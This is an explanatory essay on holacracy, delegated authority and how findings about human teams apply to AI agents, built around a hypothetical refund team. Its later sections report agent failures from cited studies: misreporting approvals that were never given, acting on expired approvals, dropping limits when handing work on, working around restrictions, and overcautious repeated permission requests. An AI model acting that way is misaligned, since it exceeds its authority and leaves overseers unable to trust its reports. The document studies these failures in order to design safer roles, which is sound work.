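This result links decision time to the quality of the outcome, which the Washington pilot could not do. Slow approvals cost the government money, and removing them saved some of it, but the saving depended on how the monitors had been doing their job. A monitor who promptly approves sensible purchases and catches bad ones is worth keeping, and so, probably, is a person who does the same for an AI agent's work.

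Narayan Ramasubbu of the University of Pittsburgh and Indranil Bardhan of the University of Texas studied autonomy in software development at an Indian company with 125,000 developers. A central unit there closely monitored projects. Senior directors wanted to know whether more freedom would help or harm performance. They gave the managers of some projects control over how far apart team members worked, how much the team's processes could vary, and how tightly to supervise the team. The researchers followed 461 projects, including 146 that received this autonomy, over 50 months between 2013 and 2018.

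Output was 39% higher in the autonomous projects than in the others, according to Texas McCombs' *Work Teams With More Freedom Perform Better*. It was measured in function points, which count what software can do for its users. Customer satisfaction was also 2.95% higher, so the teams do not seem to have raised output by making worse software. Bardhan's explanation, in UT Austin's *Giving Project Teams More Autonomy Boosts Productivity and Customer Satisfaction* (2022), is that there is "no one right way" to run a project and that teams can judge what suits theirs.

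This is much better evidence of performance than anything from a holacratic company. It covers hundreds of projects, includes data from before and after the change, and measures what customers received. But the directors granted autonomy to "certain teams", and if they favoured teams that were about to improve anyway, the 39% figure is too high. The projects also kept their managers, who gained most of the new freedom. The study therefore supports moving decisions from headquarters to project managers, but provides much less evidence about removing the managers.

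School autonomy has produced similar but smaller gains. Jackson (2025) estimates in *When Decentralization Works* that autonomy raised pupils' achievement by about 0.1 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 54th percentile. It cost very little, but some schools got worse, and schools with high-performing principals gained more. Lee and Green found a comparable split among employees, though in satisfaction rather than results. The benefit of delegating more freely is therefore likely to depend heavily on who receives the authority.

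### Hierarchy within teams

Researchers have also tested whether teams do better when their members have more equal power and status. *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.08 between hierarchy and performance. The correlation between hierarchy and viability, a team's capacity to keep working together, was −0.11.

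These effects are very small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, and by this measure hierarchy accounts for well under 1% of the differences in performance between teams. The results don't support expecting a large gain from flattening teams. They also don't support the belief that teams need a strong hierarchy to coordinate, because the predicted benefits for coordination mostly failed to appear.

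Hierarchy did harm mainly by making teams prone to conflict, and the harm was greater where members had different skills or where the hierarchy itself could change. Greer and colleagues also reported more harm in teams with unstable membership, but withdrew that conclusion after correcting a coding error. Hierarchy was more helpful when the task was ambiguous, perhaps because someone has to decide what the team is trying to do.

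The finding about changeable hierarchies raises a concern about holacracy, whose members can revise roles at any governance meeting. If people fight over positions that can change, frequent revision might cause more conflict. Holacracy's strict procedure may prevent this, but Greer and colleagues did not test it. They studied differences in power and status within teams, and a self-managing organisation can have many such differences, as Valve does.

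Flat teams may also benefit from a good deal of structure. *Structure and Learning in Self-Managed Teams* argues that specialised jobs, written rules and some hierarchy can help such teams learn when their tasks are stable, because this structure encourages members to share information and reduces conflict. The claim that hierarchy helps partly conflicts with the results of Greer and colleagues. The paper's argument is easier to reconcile with holacracy, which removes managers and adds many written rules.

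### Satisfaction under holacracy

The most direct comparison of holacratic and ordinary workplaces is a survey by Weirauch, Galliker and Elfering (2023), reported in *Holacracy, a modern form of organizational governance*. They questioned 95 employees of holacratic companies in Switzerland and Germany, and matched about half of them by age, gender and industry with people from a Swiss survey of 2,846 workers.

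The holacracy employees felt more appreciated at work than the comparison group, averaging 5.33 out of 7 against 4.14. They also reported fewer "illegitimate tasks", meaning work that seems unnecessary or that someone else should be doing. They averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, against 2.78. By the usual conventions, the difference in appreciation is large (0.81 standard deviations) and the difference in illegitimate tasks is moderate (0.57).

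Holacracy could plausibly cause both differences. Written roles make it easier to see who does what, and people who keep receiving work that isn't theirs can propose a change. But the researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn, from companies that publicly said they used holacracy. The sample therefore excluded people who had left in frustration and companies that had given the system up. It also leaned towards people with authority, since 38% had served as lead link.

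The timing is also a problem, because the comparison group answered in February 2020 and the holacracy employees answered the following winter, and the pandemic began in between. The study measured employees' satisfaction with holacracy but did not compare their job satisfaction with anyone else's. More anxious employees were less satisfied with holacracy, but Weirauch and colleagues note that anxious people tend to be less satisfied with their jobs in general.

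Comparing two parts of the same company avoids some of these difficulties. Battistelli did this at a French industrial firm that had "liberated" one unit but not another, giving employees in the first more power. With only one unit on each side, however, a better local manager or an easier product could explain any difference between them. Wider research on self-managing organisations also gives reason for caution. *Autonomy and engagement in self-managing organizations* cites early reports from practice in which some employees felt no more engaged than before.

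### How much each study can establish

The table ranks the main studies by how well they can show that a change in authority caused a result.

| Study | Comparison | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bandiera and colleagues | Experiment with 600 officers | Moving purchasing authority lowered prices in Punjab |
| Lee and Green | Randomised experiment in one organisation | Decentralisation improved work for high performers and worsened it for low performers |
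| Ramasubbu and Bardhan | 461 projects, before and after a policy change | Project autonomy probably raised output at one company |
| Jackson | Schools as their autonomy increased | Autonomy probably raised achievement on average, but not everywhere |
| Greer and colleagues | 54 earlier studies | More hierarchical teams perform slightly worse, for reasons that may vary |
| Weirauch and colleagues | Matched survey | Current holacracy employees feel more appreciated than similar workers |
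| DeAngelo | About 20 people over time | One group got through its agenda faster with practice |

Ranking the studies by closeness to holacracy would give a very different order. DeAngelo's group used the whole system, while the Punjab officers never held a governance meeting. The studies near the top of the present ranking are solid evidence on whether people use wider decision rights well. The Washington pilot is almost the only evidence on how holacracy's own rules affect speed.

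A future trial could fill this gap with little extra work. IT departments usually log when a customer asks for something, when someone starts on it, and whether the customer comes back with the same problem. If teams were assigned as they were at WaTech, these records would show whether holacracy shortened the time to act and the time to a good result, without relying on people's opinions of the meetings.

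## How to tell whether a finding about people applies to agents

Nearly all the evidence on holacracy and delegated authority comes from studies of people, and only some of it should hold for AI agents. Observing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to tell which findings apply, because an agent can behave exactly like a person for a different reason.

### A test in four steps

Anyone who wants to apply a finding about people to agents can check it in four steps:

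1. State the finding, as narrowly as the evidence allows.
2. Name the mechanism that produced it.
3. List what the mechanism needs. Common requirements are limited attention, fear, status, fatigue, private knowledge and a stake in the outcome.
4. Look for direct evidence that agents have what the mechanism needs, such as an experiment on agents or a log of their work.

The last step, testing the agents, is easy to skip. One can argue that an agent has no career to fear for, or that a model trained on human writing must have picked up human habits. Both arguments sound reasonable but often lead to opposite predictions, so the test is necessary.

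Some of the requirements have rough counterparts in agents. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, which is a little like limited attention. An agent has private knowledge if it alone has opened a file.

The check leads to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it fits | What to do with the human remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to agents | Agents have everything the mechanism needs | Use it for people and agents alike |
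| Applies only to the people in the team | Agents lack something the mechanism needs and don't show the behaviour | Keep it for the people |
| Appears in agents from a different cause | Agents show the behaviour without the human mechanism | Find a remedy that fits the agents' cause |
| Untested | Nobody has checked agents directly | Treat it as a guess and try it on a small scale |

In Punjab, slow approvals raised what the government paid for goods. This was partly because of waiting, and an agent that needs approval for its next action also has to wait. Slow approval is therefore a problem for agents too, although the size of the saving in Punjab may not carry over to them. Lee and Green's finding that high performers became more inclined to stay applies only to the people in the team, since an agent cannot resign.

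Agents are easiest to misjudge when they behave like people but for different reasons. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that members of a group may cooperate because they share expectations, because they benefit from cooperating, or because they imitate one another. An observer cannot tell these groups apart until conditions change. If cooperation stops benefiting its members, a group that cooperated only for the benefit will probably stop, while one with a shared sense of what is right may continue.

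### Why people with authority do not use it

People who receive authority under holacracy may keep asking for approval, as Rick Kahler's employees did. Valkiainen tries to explain why in *The human side of self-managing organizations* (February 2026). He followed a company as it adopted holacracy, using ethnographic action research, in which the researcher observes an organisation from the inside while helping it to change. Minnaar (2026), in *Learned Helplessness at Work*, describes the company as a post-Soviet manufacturing firm and says the study lasted 12 months.

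Some employees flourished under the new system, while others hesitated or went back to their former managers for approval. Valkiainen's thesis, *Enabling Human Flourishing and Organizational Antifragility Through Unlearning the Learned Helplessness* (2026), describes early meetings that felt forced, with people unusually silent, as if holding back.

The former managers had an urge to step in and decide, which Valkiainen calls the "strongness reflex". In Valkiainen's account, this urge and the employees' habit of deferring reinforce each other. When an employee defers, it encourages the manager to step in, and the employee learns from this to defer again. Eventually the old hierarchy returns, even though the formal titles are gone.

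Valkiainen attributes the deference to learned helplessness, an idea that the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier introduced in 1967. People who repeatedly face situations they cannot control may stop trying and stay passive even when they regain control. Because of years of close supervision, the company's employees still failed to recognise that they had authority, waited when they could have acted, and felt anxious about acting.

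He also identified three conditions that helped people recover. They needed clear boundaries around their roles, had to start acting on a role's purpose without being told, and had to learn to handle difficult interactions with colleagues, including open disagreement, that a manager would once have settled.

This is a detailed account of one company, with no comparison group. Valkiainen was not a neutral observer, since he had trained as a holacracy practitioner with HolacracyOne and a former colleague had invited him in to help make the culture more proactive. He kept an audio journal, discussed his interpretations with other researchers and checked some of them with employees, but he says the findings need testing elsewhere. He expects the problem to be worse where people are used to large differences in power.

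Employees may also have had good reasons to wait. Leaders sometimes take authority back, as one did at Google, and anyone who has seen this would be sensible to check before acting alone. Valkiainen's advice partly supports this, since he warns that a former manager who overrules people even occasionally signals that their autonomy is conditional.

People who are helpless need practice and support, while people who are cautious need proof that nobody will overrule them. Once cautious people have that proof, they will probably start using their authority fairly soon. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from a year in one firm, where employees were learning new habits while managers were learning to stay out of the way.

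### When an agent keeps asking for permission

Suppose the refund team's payment agent is allowed to send any refund under £50 without asking, but it keeps asking Joan to approve refunds of £12. To Joan, this looks much like what Valkiainen saw.

One finding is that role-holders who could decide alone keep asking someone else. The proposed explanation is that years of being controlled taught them not to act. This explanation holds only if they remember those years, feel anxious about acting, and have somebody who keeps stepping in.

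A newly started agent has no such years behind it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that developers set an agent's role by configuration, and that telling a language model something does not change the model. The model can use the information during the current session, but the next user's session starts without it. To change the model, a developer has to retrain at least part of it.

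An agent's past can still affect it in two ways. Developers use human feedback to shape a model's behaviour in training. If the people giving it preferred answers in which the model checked first, the model may keep checking in every team that uses it, however that team treats it. Developers can also give an agent a long-term memory, which is a store of notes on earlier work. If the payment agent's notes include ten refunds that Joan reversed, it may ask her about the eleventh.

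Karim can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and running the same refunds again:

- He can delete any instruction such as "check with Joan if unsure".
- He can state the £50 limit in the agent's role, in case the old wording was ambiguous.
- He can start the agent with an empty memory.

If the requests stop after one of these changes, he has probably found the cause. If they continue through all three, training is the most likely explanation, and he can try another model. He couldn't run this experiment on an employee, because nobody can temporarily clear a person's memory.

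When an agent asks too often because of its instructions or training, the right verdict is "appears in agents from a different cause". No one has tested whether a record of being overruled can make an agent defer in the way Valkiainen describes.

This difference affects which remedies will work. Clear role boundaries should help both employees and agents. Valkiainen also recommends giving people repeated, low-risk chances to make decisions, so that they gain confidence. An agent that starts each day with an empty memory gains nothing from yesterday's practice, so the team would do better to correct its instructions. Joan, however, is a person with a budget to protect. If she enjoys being asked, or reverses refunds that the agent was allowed to make, Valkiainen's account of former managers may fit her.

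### Conventions among language models

Language models learned from human text, and groups of agents built on them can reproduce some of the social behaviour of human groups. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on conventions, which are arbitrary habits that a group shares, such as shaking hands.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five turns but was never told that it belonged to a group.

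The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Researchers had earlier found that people playing naming games also form conventions without a leader.

The agents also developed preferences as a group that they didn't have individually, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed them. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about half the time. By their third turn, the agents leaned towards M, and groups then settled on it more often than on Q.

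In another version, the researchers waited until a group had settled on a letter, then added agents that always used the other letter. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The general finding therefore carried over to agents, but the 25% figure did not.

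In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) looked for the mechanism by running a similar game 432 times with 16 agents, each of which could meet only three neighbours. They then compared two simple rules for predicting an agent's choice. Under the first, the agent repeats whatever has earned it the most points. Under the second, it guesses its partner's choice from those of recent partners, and picks the same. The second rule fitted the agents' choices better.

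Groups can form conventions without a leader. Their members need a memory of past encounters and a reason to match each other's choices, but they don't need fear, status or friendship. The finding therefore applies to agents, at least when they have both the memory and the reason to match.

However, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave the agents a reason to match by telling each one that its "sole objective is to maximize your personal score". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises this as a general objection to such experiments. These experiments show that agents can sustain norms once somebody gives them a stake, but not what agents treat as important when nobody has set a payoff. At work, what an agent treats as important depends on its training and instructions. A team that wants to know whether its agents have a stake in some outcome should start by reading what it told them to pursue.

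These habits could matter in a self-managing team, because agents that read one another's messages may form expectations that aren't in the written rules. For instance, the refund team's agents might start marking every unclear claim "pending". A new agent would pick up the habit from the others, and Karim might not notice until the pending claims had piled up.

More memory does not always help a group of agents agree on such habits. When each agent in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's looser networks remembered two turns, pairs ended up matching 99.6% of the time. When each remembered ten, they matched 85.2% of the time, probably because old and conflicting experiences kept influencing the agents' choices. Agents with the longer memory settled about three times faster in networks made of tighter clusters than in the looser ones, but different clusters tended to keep different letters.

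Ashery and colleagues' results are also relevant to the payment agent. After one turn, agents built on the model Llama 3.1 kept a letter 99.4% of the time if it had just worked and dropped it 97.3% of the time if it had just failed. A short record of failure was enough to change what these agents did, so a record of reversed refunds could plausibly change how often an agent asks for permission.

Other human mechanisms may be weaker in agents. Muralidharan and colleagues had 12 agents play a game in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group shared it equally. An agent could keep all its points and still receive a share.

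In some versions of the game, agents rated one another, and those with poor ratings had less chance of joining good groups. Agents that gave less than their partners received worse ratings, but the ratings did little to make them give more in the next round. Group discussion had an additional effect more than five times as large. Reputation is one of the main ways people enforce norms, but these agents mostly carried on as before when they lost access to partners. The threat may have been too mild, since the game completely excluded fewer than 1% of them.

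The researchers also asked each agent privately what others usually gave and what an agent ought to give, and fed the answers into its later decisions. This alone raised contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 points, depending on the model. Asking agents to state what they expect of one another might be an easy way to make them cooperate. A researcher who asks agents about their norms may also be changing those norms.

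Results like these vary a good deal between models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which agents conformed to their peers, and others in which they learned to punish agents that failed to punish rule-breakers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites a study using a game like Muralidharan and colleagues', in which OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated far less than some older kinds of model. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. A finding applies only to the models tested, so a team that changes its model should check again.

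### People and agents in the same team

Experiments on agents alone cannot show how people behave towards them. The largest experiment on this, Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), recruited 2,234 people online in October 2024 and randomly assigned 976 of them a human partner and 1,258 an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, chatting and editing in a shared workspace. The agent could write and edit text, choose or generate images, and send messages, but it could not submit an advertisement. The researchers told participants who their partner was only at the end, though 94.5% of those paired with an agent had already guessed.

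| Measure | People with an agent, compared with people in human pairs |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Messages per person | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text work done by the partner | 58%, against 50% |
| Text quality, out of 7 | 0.32 higher |
| Image quality, out of 7 | 0.14 lower |

People paired with an agent wrote less themselves than people paired with another person, and spent more effort telling their partner what to write. Their advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of these advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. Overall, the advertisements made with an agent did about as well as those made by two people.

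The 50% gain is in output per person and doesn't count the agent as a worker. Two people together still produced more than one person with an agent. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each advertisement, whereas a person with an agent could submit one alone, which may account for part of the gain. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so Ju and Aral cannot say how much the agent added to what one person would have produced without it.

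Their most useful result for the four-step test concerns friendly conversation. In human pairs, people who devoted a larger share of their messages to rapport and feelings produced more advertisements, with a share ten percentage points higher associated with about 0.4 more per person. Among people working with an agent, that advantage disappeared, and a larger share of friendly messages was associated with lower quality. Messages about the task showed roughly the reverse pattern and were associated with better work when the partner was an agent.

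A likely mechanism is that friendly conversation builds trust, which makes it easier for people to coordinate and admit mistakes. This mechanism requires feelings and some prospect of a relationship. The evidence suggests that the benefit applies only to the people in the team, but it isn't conclusive. Ju and Aral assigned partners at random and let people choose how to talk to them, so those who chatted to an agent may have been less interested in the task or less used to working with AI.

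Ruth could reasonably tell her colleagues to be brief and specific with the agents. She should be more careful about replacing a colleague with an agent, since that might also remove the friendly talk that helped the remaining people work together. Ju and Aral studied pairs, so they could not measure this effect.

Working with a stranger for forty minutes is also very different from doing a job. *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* (2026) describes a five-month trial that placed an agent in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The teams included researchers, product developers and technical support staff. The agent summarised discussions, answered questions and sometimes commented on how people were communicating, for instance by suggesting that they take a conversation offline when it was going badly. It produced more than 11,000 responses.

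Teams could give this agent the same access as a human colleague, but anyone could stop it from reading a message or document by adding the tag "#NoAgent". In Ju and Aral's experiment, the agent saw everything in the workspace. In an ordinary workplace, people prefer not to share some things, and an agent cannot take account of what they hide from it. If Karim tags a note about a suspicious customer, the assessment agent may approve that customer's next claim. A new employee whom nobody had told about the customer could make the same mistake, so this is one human problem that applies to agents with very little change.

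## Writing the role an agent will hold

Self-managing companies have written hundreds of roles for people, and their experience is a useful guide to writing one for an agent. Zappos reached about seven roles per employee. By October 2020, Springest, a Dutch training marketplace, had 629 roles for about 60 employees, or roughly ten each.

The roles also changed constantly. In *Power to All or Few People?*, a study of how unevenly Springest's staff shared influence, Wurm, Mendling and colleagues extracted 36,645 role changes from the company's task software. These covered a little more than seven years, or about 14 changes a day including weekends. Springest did well financially and won awards as an employer, so having so many roles did it no obvious harm. Employees of some other companies have struggled more with this much detail.

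### What detailed roles did to people's work

In *Das Wuchern der Formalstruktur* ("The Proliferation of Formal Structure"), Sua-Ngam-Iam and Kühl (2021) looked for unwanted effects of holacracy in five companies with 25 to 500 employees. Three were in information technology, one made and sold consumer goods, and one was a wholesaler. The research team held 65 interviews with 49 people, observed nine meetings and discussed its ideas with groups of staff.

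Roles multiplied in these companies, partly because turning a role into a circle split it into several roles. When one company did this with purchasing, an employee ended up with separate roles for choosing products, talking to suppliers and planning stock. Some people also took on more roles than they had time for because they liked having them. The accountabilities of a single circle could fill more than 100 printed pages.

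Roles tended to stay in the official records after they were no longer needed. One circle ran out of work, but nobody dissolved it. Colleagues noticed only when one of them lost his temper because nobody in the circle would help him, and it turned out that its listed contact had left the company. Sua-Ngam-Iam and Kühl argue that this happens because organisations usually respond to a problem by adding a role or a rule, and seldom remove an old one at the same time.

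Written roles are meant to tell people what to expect of each other, but an employee at one company said that many colleagues didn't know which roles existed, or even which ones they held. A woman at another had nearly resigned because she couldn't find her way around. The researchers blame the amount of text and, above all, the constant changes to it. Anyone could look up the current roles, but this didn't help much because they might soon change.

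People also did less outside their written roles. Some employees behaved as if they needed a role before they could do anything, which is the opposite of what holacracy intends. One said that if no role covers a task, nobody takes it on. Sua-Ngam-Iam and Kühl suggest this happens because a detailed job description shows employees exactly what they can refuse without risking their jobs, whereas a vague one leaves them unsure what the company may demand, so refusing a task is risky.

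The researchers set out to find side effects, relied mostly on interviews, and had no comparison group of ordinary companies, where many people also say "that's not my job". The study is good evidence that detailed roles can have these effects, but it can't show how common they are.

### Agents that chose their own roles

If written roles cause this much trouble, it might be better to let agents choose their own. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, recommends this after an experiment with more than 25,000 runs, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. She tested eight protocols, meaning procedures for dividing up the work, and reports four of them in detail:

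- Under Coordinator, one agent analyses the task and assigns roles to the others, which then work at the same time.
- Under Sequential, agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of all the earlier agents, then picks its own role or sits the task out.
- Under Broadcast, agents announce the roles they intend to take, then all make their final choices at once.
- Under Shared, agents choose at the same time and see only a record of roles from earlier tasks.

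The tasks were artificial and had four levels of difficulty. The easiest included a security review of one software interface, and the hardest were disputes between a chief executive, lawyers and a finance chief that had no single right answer. The main comparison used the third level, whose tasks had several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. A separate model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from one to four on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so scores could range from 0.25 to 1.

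Groups of 16 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.875 (14 points out of 16) under Sequential and 0.767 (slightly more than 12 points) under Coordinator, so Sequential scored 14% higher. Its advantage was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

This doesn't show that agents should choose their own roles, because the two protocols differ in more than that. Agents under Sequential also see what the others have finished, while agents under Coordinator don't. Dochkina's pilot, which ran all four protocols with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, helps to separate the two:

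| | Agents can't see the others' finished work | Agents can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent assigns the roles | Coordinator: 0.640 | No result |
| Agents choose their own roles | Broadcast: 0.510; Shared: 0.503 | Sequential: 0.724 |

Agents that chose their roles without seeing any finished work often duplicated one another's roles, and they did considerably worse than agents with a coordinator. Seeing finished work therefore probably accounts for much of Sequential's success, which is also Dochkina's main explanation. The untested combination is agents that work in sequence but have their roles assigned in advance. If they scored as well as Sequential, that would suggest that letting agents choose their roles had added nothing.

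Letting agents see finished work also has drawbacks. Sixteen agents working in turn take longer than sixteen working at once, and each may trust the previous one too much. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that settled on a confident probability even though the later ones never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

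In a closer comparison, Dochkina tested fixed against freely chosen roles in groups of eight agents. Free choice raised the score from 0.574 to 0.594 (3.5%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lowered it from 0.574 to 0.519 (9.6%) with GLM-5. She concludes that only models above a certain capability level benefit from choosing their roles. But two models are too few to establish a threshold, and elsewhere in the paper she counts GLM-5 among the strong models.

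The gain for Claude is only about a third of a point out of 16, and no human checked the scores. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may favour long answers. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judges built on different models sometimes disagreed about why the same run had failed. Diagnosing a failure is a different task from scoring answers, but a gap this small could easily disappear with another judge.

### Specialisms and limits on authority

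A "role" can mean a specialism, such as security analyst or translator, or a limit on authority, which sets what the role-holder may spend, change or disclose. Separating these two meanings resolves much of the apparent conflict between Dochkina's advice to drop roles and holacracy's use of them.

An agent needs only a different instruction to switch specialism, whereas an architect who becomes an analyst needs retraining. In one set of ten tasks, Dochkina's 16 Claude agents took on 115 different roles. There is little reason to fix an agent's specialism for months in advance, although GLM-5's results suggest that some models do better when someone else chooses it for each task.

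An agent's limits on authority need to stay the same when its specialism changes. If a claim arrives in German, the refund team's assessment agent can switch to translating it without anyone's approval. But if it could also decide to take on payments, the same agent would be approving claims and paying them, and a mistaken approval would go straight through to the customer's account.

Dochkina's experiment couldn't reveal this danger, because her agents produced plans and analyses for a judge to score. Her proposal for real organisations does limit agents to controlling working arrangements, such as how many items to process at once. People alone would set the mission and values, and would approve any change to standards such as metrics and audits.

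An agent can also have the right specialism but too little authority. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files and access rights had to work together. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and each had a written brief. In one software release, a security agent correctly marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but its message could not stop a release, and the agent in charge shipped the package anyway.

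Holacracy describes a role's work and its limits in the same document. Accountabilities mostly describe the work, while domains and policies set the limits. For an agent, it is better to keep the two separate, so that the coordinator agent can change the specialism for each task but only people can change the limits.

### How agents fail in the roles they have

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the best-known classification of how teams of agents fail. They collected more than 200 transcripts from seven systems, mostly doing programming and mathematics. Three experts labelled some of the transcripts, and a language model labelled most of the rest. The experts often disagreed at first and had to rewrite their definitions before they could label new transcripts consistently.

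The paper lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups. In its April 2025 version, 42% of failures came from how people had specified the system, 37% from poor coordination between agents, and 21% from poor checking of the result. Failing to ask for clarification made up 12% of all failures, ignoring a requirement of the task 11%, and an agent stepping outside its role only 0.5%.

That last figure offers limited reassurance, because an agent writing a chess program has little authority to exceed. Role-breaking was much more common when agents negotiated with or advised one another. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 such conversations and found that agents often dropped their role and mirrored the other side. The rate reached 70% for some combinations of model and subject, and was still 32.8% with advanced reasoning models. The problem appeared in longer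 conversations, from about seven turns. Requiring structured responses at certain points cut the rate to 9%.

A payment agent that deals with a customer's own AI agent could drift in this way and end up arguing for the customer. The team can reduce the risk by keeping such exchanges short and using a form with fixed fields.

Better role descriptions help. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the roles in ChatDev, a system whose agents imitate a software company, and its success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model and the same requests. Separately adding a check of the finished program against the purpose of the task helped more, raising success by 15.6 percentage points. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the same classification to three other models, also found that faulty checking strongly predicted failure.

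Clear wording can also fail completely. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version of the word game Wordle, with a new word every day. It produced a game with a short fixed list of words. When they explicitly asked for a game without a fixed list, it produced another fixed list and some new errors.

These systems used models such as GPT-4o, which are now old, but newer models have related problems. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often altered limits when they passed work on, for instance dropping a price ceiling or the need for approval, which they call "scope distortion". Some agents acted on approvals that had expired. Another reported that it had an approval when the agent leading its team could find no record of one. In the whole collection, no agent went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim.

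The researchers don't estimate how often each failure occurs, and many of their agents represented parties with conflicting interests. The refund team's agents are all on the same side, so they have less reason to mislead one another. But the payment agent still depends on messages from the coordinator and assessment agents, and a message that left out a condition or reported an approval nobody gave would cost the retailer money.

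### A role for the refund team

Suppose Ruth sets up the payment agent with this prompt: "You are an experienced refund specialist. Process refunds promptly, keep customers happy and escalate problems when necessary." This instruction describes a specialism but sets no limits.

A customer then reports a cracked kettle that cost £38, plus £5 for delivery. Karim's rules require a photograph and don't cover delivery. The assessment agent writes "looks fine, photo to follow", and the coordinator agent passes the case on as "refund in full". The customer has written twice, so there are two requests for the same kettle, and the payment agent sends £43 for each. The photograph never arrives.

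| Missing from the role | What the payment agent does | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as approval | Treats "looks fine, photo to follow" as a yes | Not asking for clarification (Cemri and colleagues) |
| Who sets the amount | Refunds delivery because the coordinator dropped Karim's condition | Scope distortion (Shekkizhar and colleagues) |
| What to check before paying | Pays both requests | Missing verification (Cemri and colleagues) |
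| When to hand over, and to whom | Spots the double payment, adds a note to the file and tells nobody | Detecting a problem without acting on it (Shekkizhar and colleagues) |

The team could replace the instruction with a full role:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Every customer with an approved claim receives the right amount, once, without delay. |
| Accountabilities | Checking the approval record and the payment log before each payment; paying refunds to the original payment method; recording each payment against its order; answering colleagues' questions about payments. |
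| Domain | The refund payment log. |
| Exclusions | This role does not decide whether a claim qualifies, set or change the amount, edit customer records, or pay into an account named in a message. |
| Hand over to Karim | When the request and the approval record disagree, the approval has expired, or the log shows an earlier payment for the same order. |
| Hand over to Joan | When a payment would exceed the role's spending limit. |
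| While waiting | Do not pay. Send the order number, the amount and the question to be answered, then continue with other cases. If no answer comes within one working day, tell Ruth. |

The agent will meet situations that nobody listed, so it needs a specific purpose to guide it. "Keep customers happy" would be a poor guide to most of them and would not rule out refunding a customer twice, which is why the purpose includes "once". The agent has to look for approval in the record because a message from another agent might be mistaken. Its domain is small because Joan controls the budget and another team controls the customer database.

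The last row covers agents that stop and then do nothing further, a failure that is easy to overlook. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, an agent holding a buyer's money until delivery recorded two conflicting tracking numbers, then kept the money indefinitely instead of refunding it. Stopping was reasonable, but a role that only specifies when to stop can leave the customer waiting indefinitely.

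The written role leaves out personality and expertise. The coordinator agent can add instructions for a particular case, such as writing to the customer in German, but it can't change the text in the table. The retailer should set up its payment system to refuse whatever the role forbids, because some agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs worked around restrictions when they couldn't otherwise reach their goal.

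After each mistake, the team will be tempted to add another line to the role, and in a year it could be as long as some in the holacratic companies. Karim can test whether a line is still useful by removing it from a copy of the agent and rerunning old cases. He should include some difficult ones, since removing a rule against paying twice would change nothing in a month without duplicate requests.

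### Which findings about roles apply to agents

Unclear roles cause problems for agents as well as people. Both need to know what the work is and where it ends, and ChatDev improved when its agents had better role descriptions. People and agents can therefore use the same written format, as long as someone also checks the results.

Constant change unsettles only the people, because they have to remember the old role and learn the new one. An agent can read its current role at the start of every task, and Dochkina's Claude agents performed well while taking new roles each time. Ruth, Karim and Joan would still have to keep track of what each agent was doing, so they have a reason not to change the agents' roles every week.

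Nobody has tested whether written roles for agents will multiply and become outdated. Dochkina's groups of eight agents invented 5,006 role names, but the agents chose their roles again for every task and left no old ones to maintain. In an ordinary company, people would write the agents' roles and store them in files, and may forget to delete them. An employee who found a former colleague's name in a role would probably ask who had taken over, but an agent might keep sending cases to the former colleague's address.

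Agents also tend to do less outside a written role, but for a different reason. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, lead agents often asked nobody for help, even when a directory listed other agents that held documents they needed. One dismissed the others as "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". Unlike the employees, these agents had no job to protect. Whether they contacted other agents depended mostly on whether the task named the missing document and who had it.

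Telling an agent where to find information would therefore probably achieve more than reassuring it that it is free to take the initiative. The payment agent's role should also state that the intake agent keeps customers' original messages and the assessment agent keeps their photographs.

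## Setting what an agent may decide without asking

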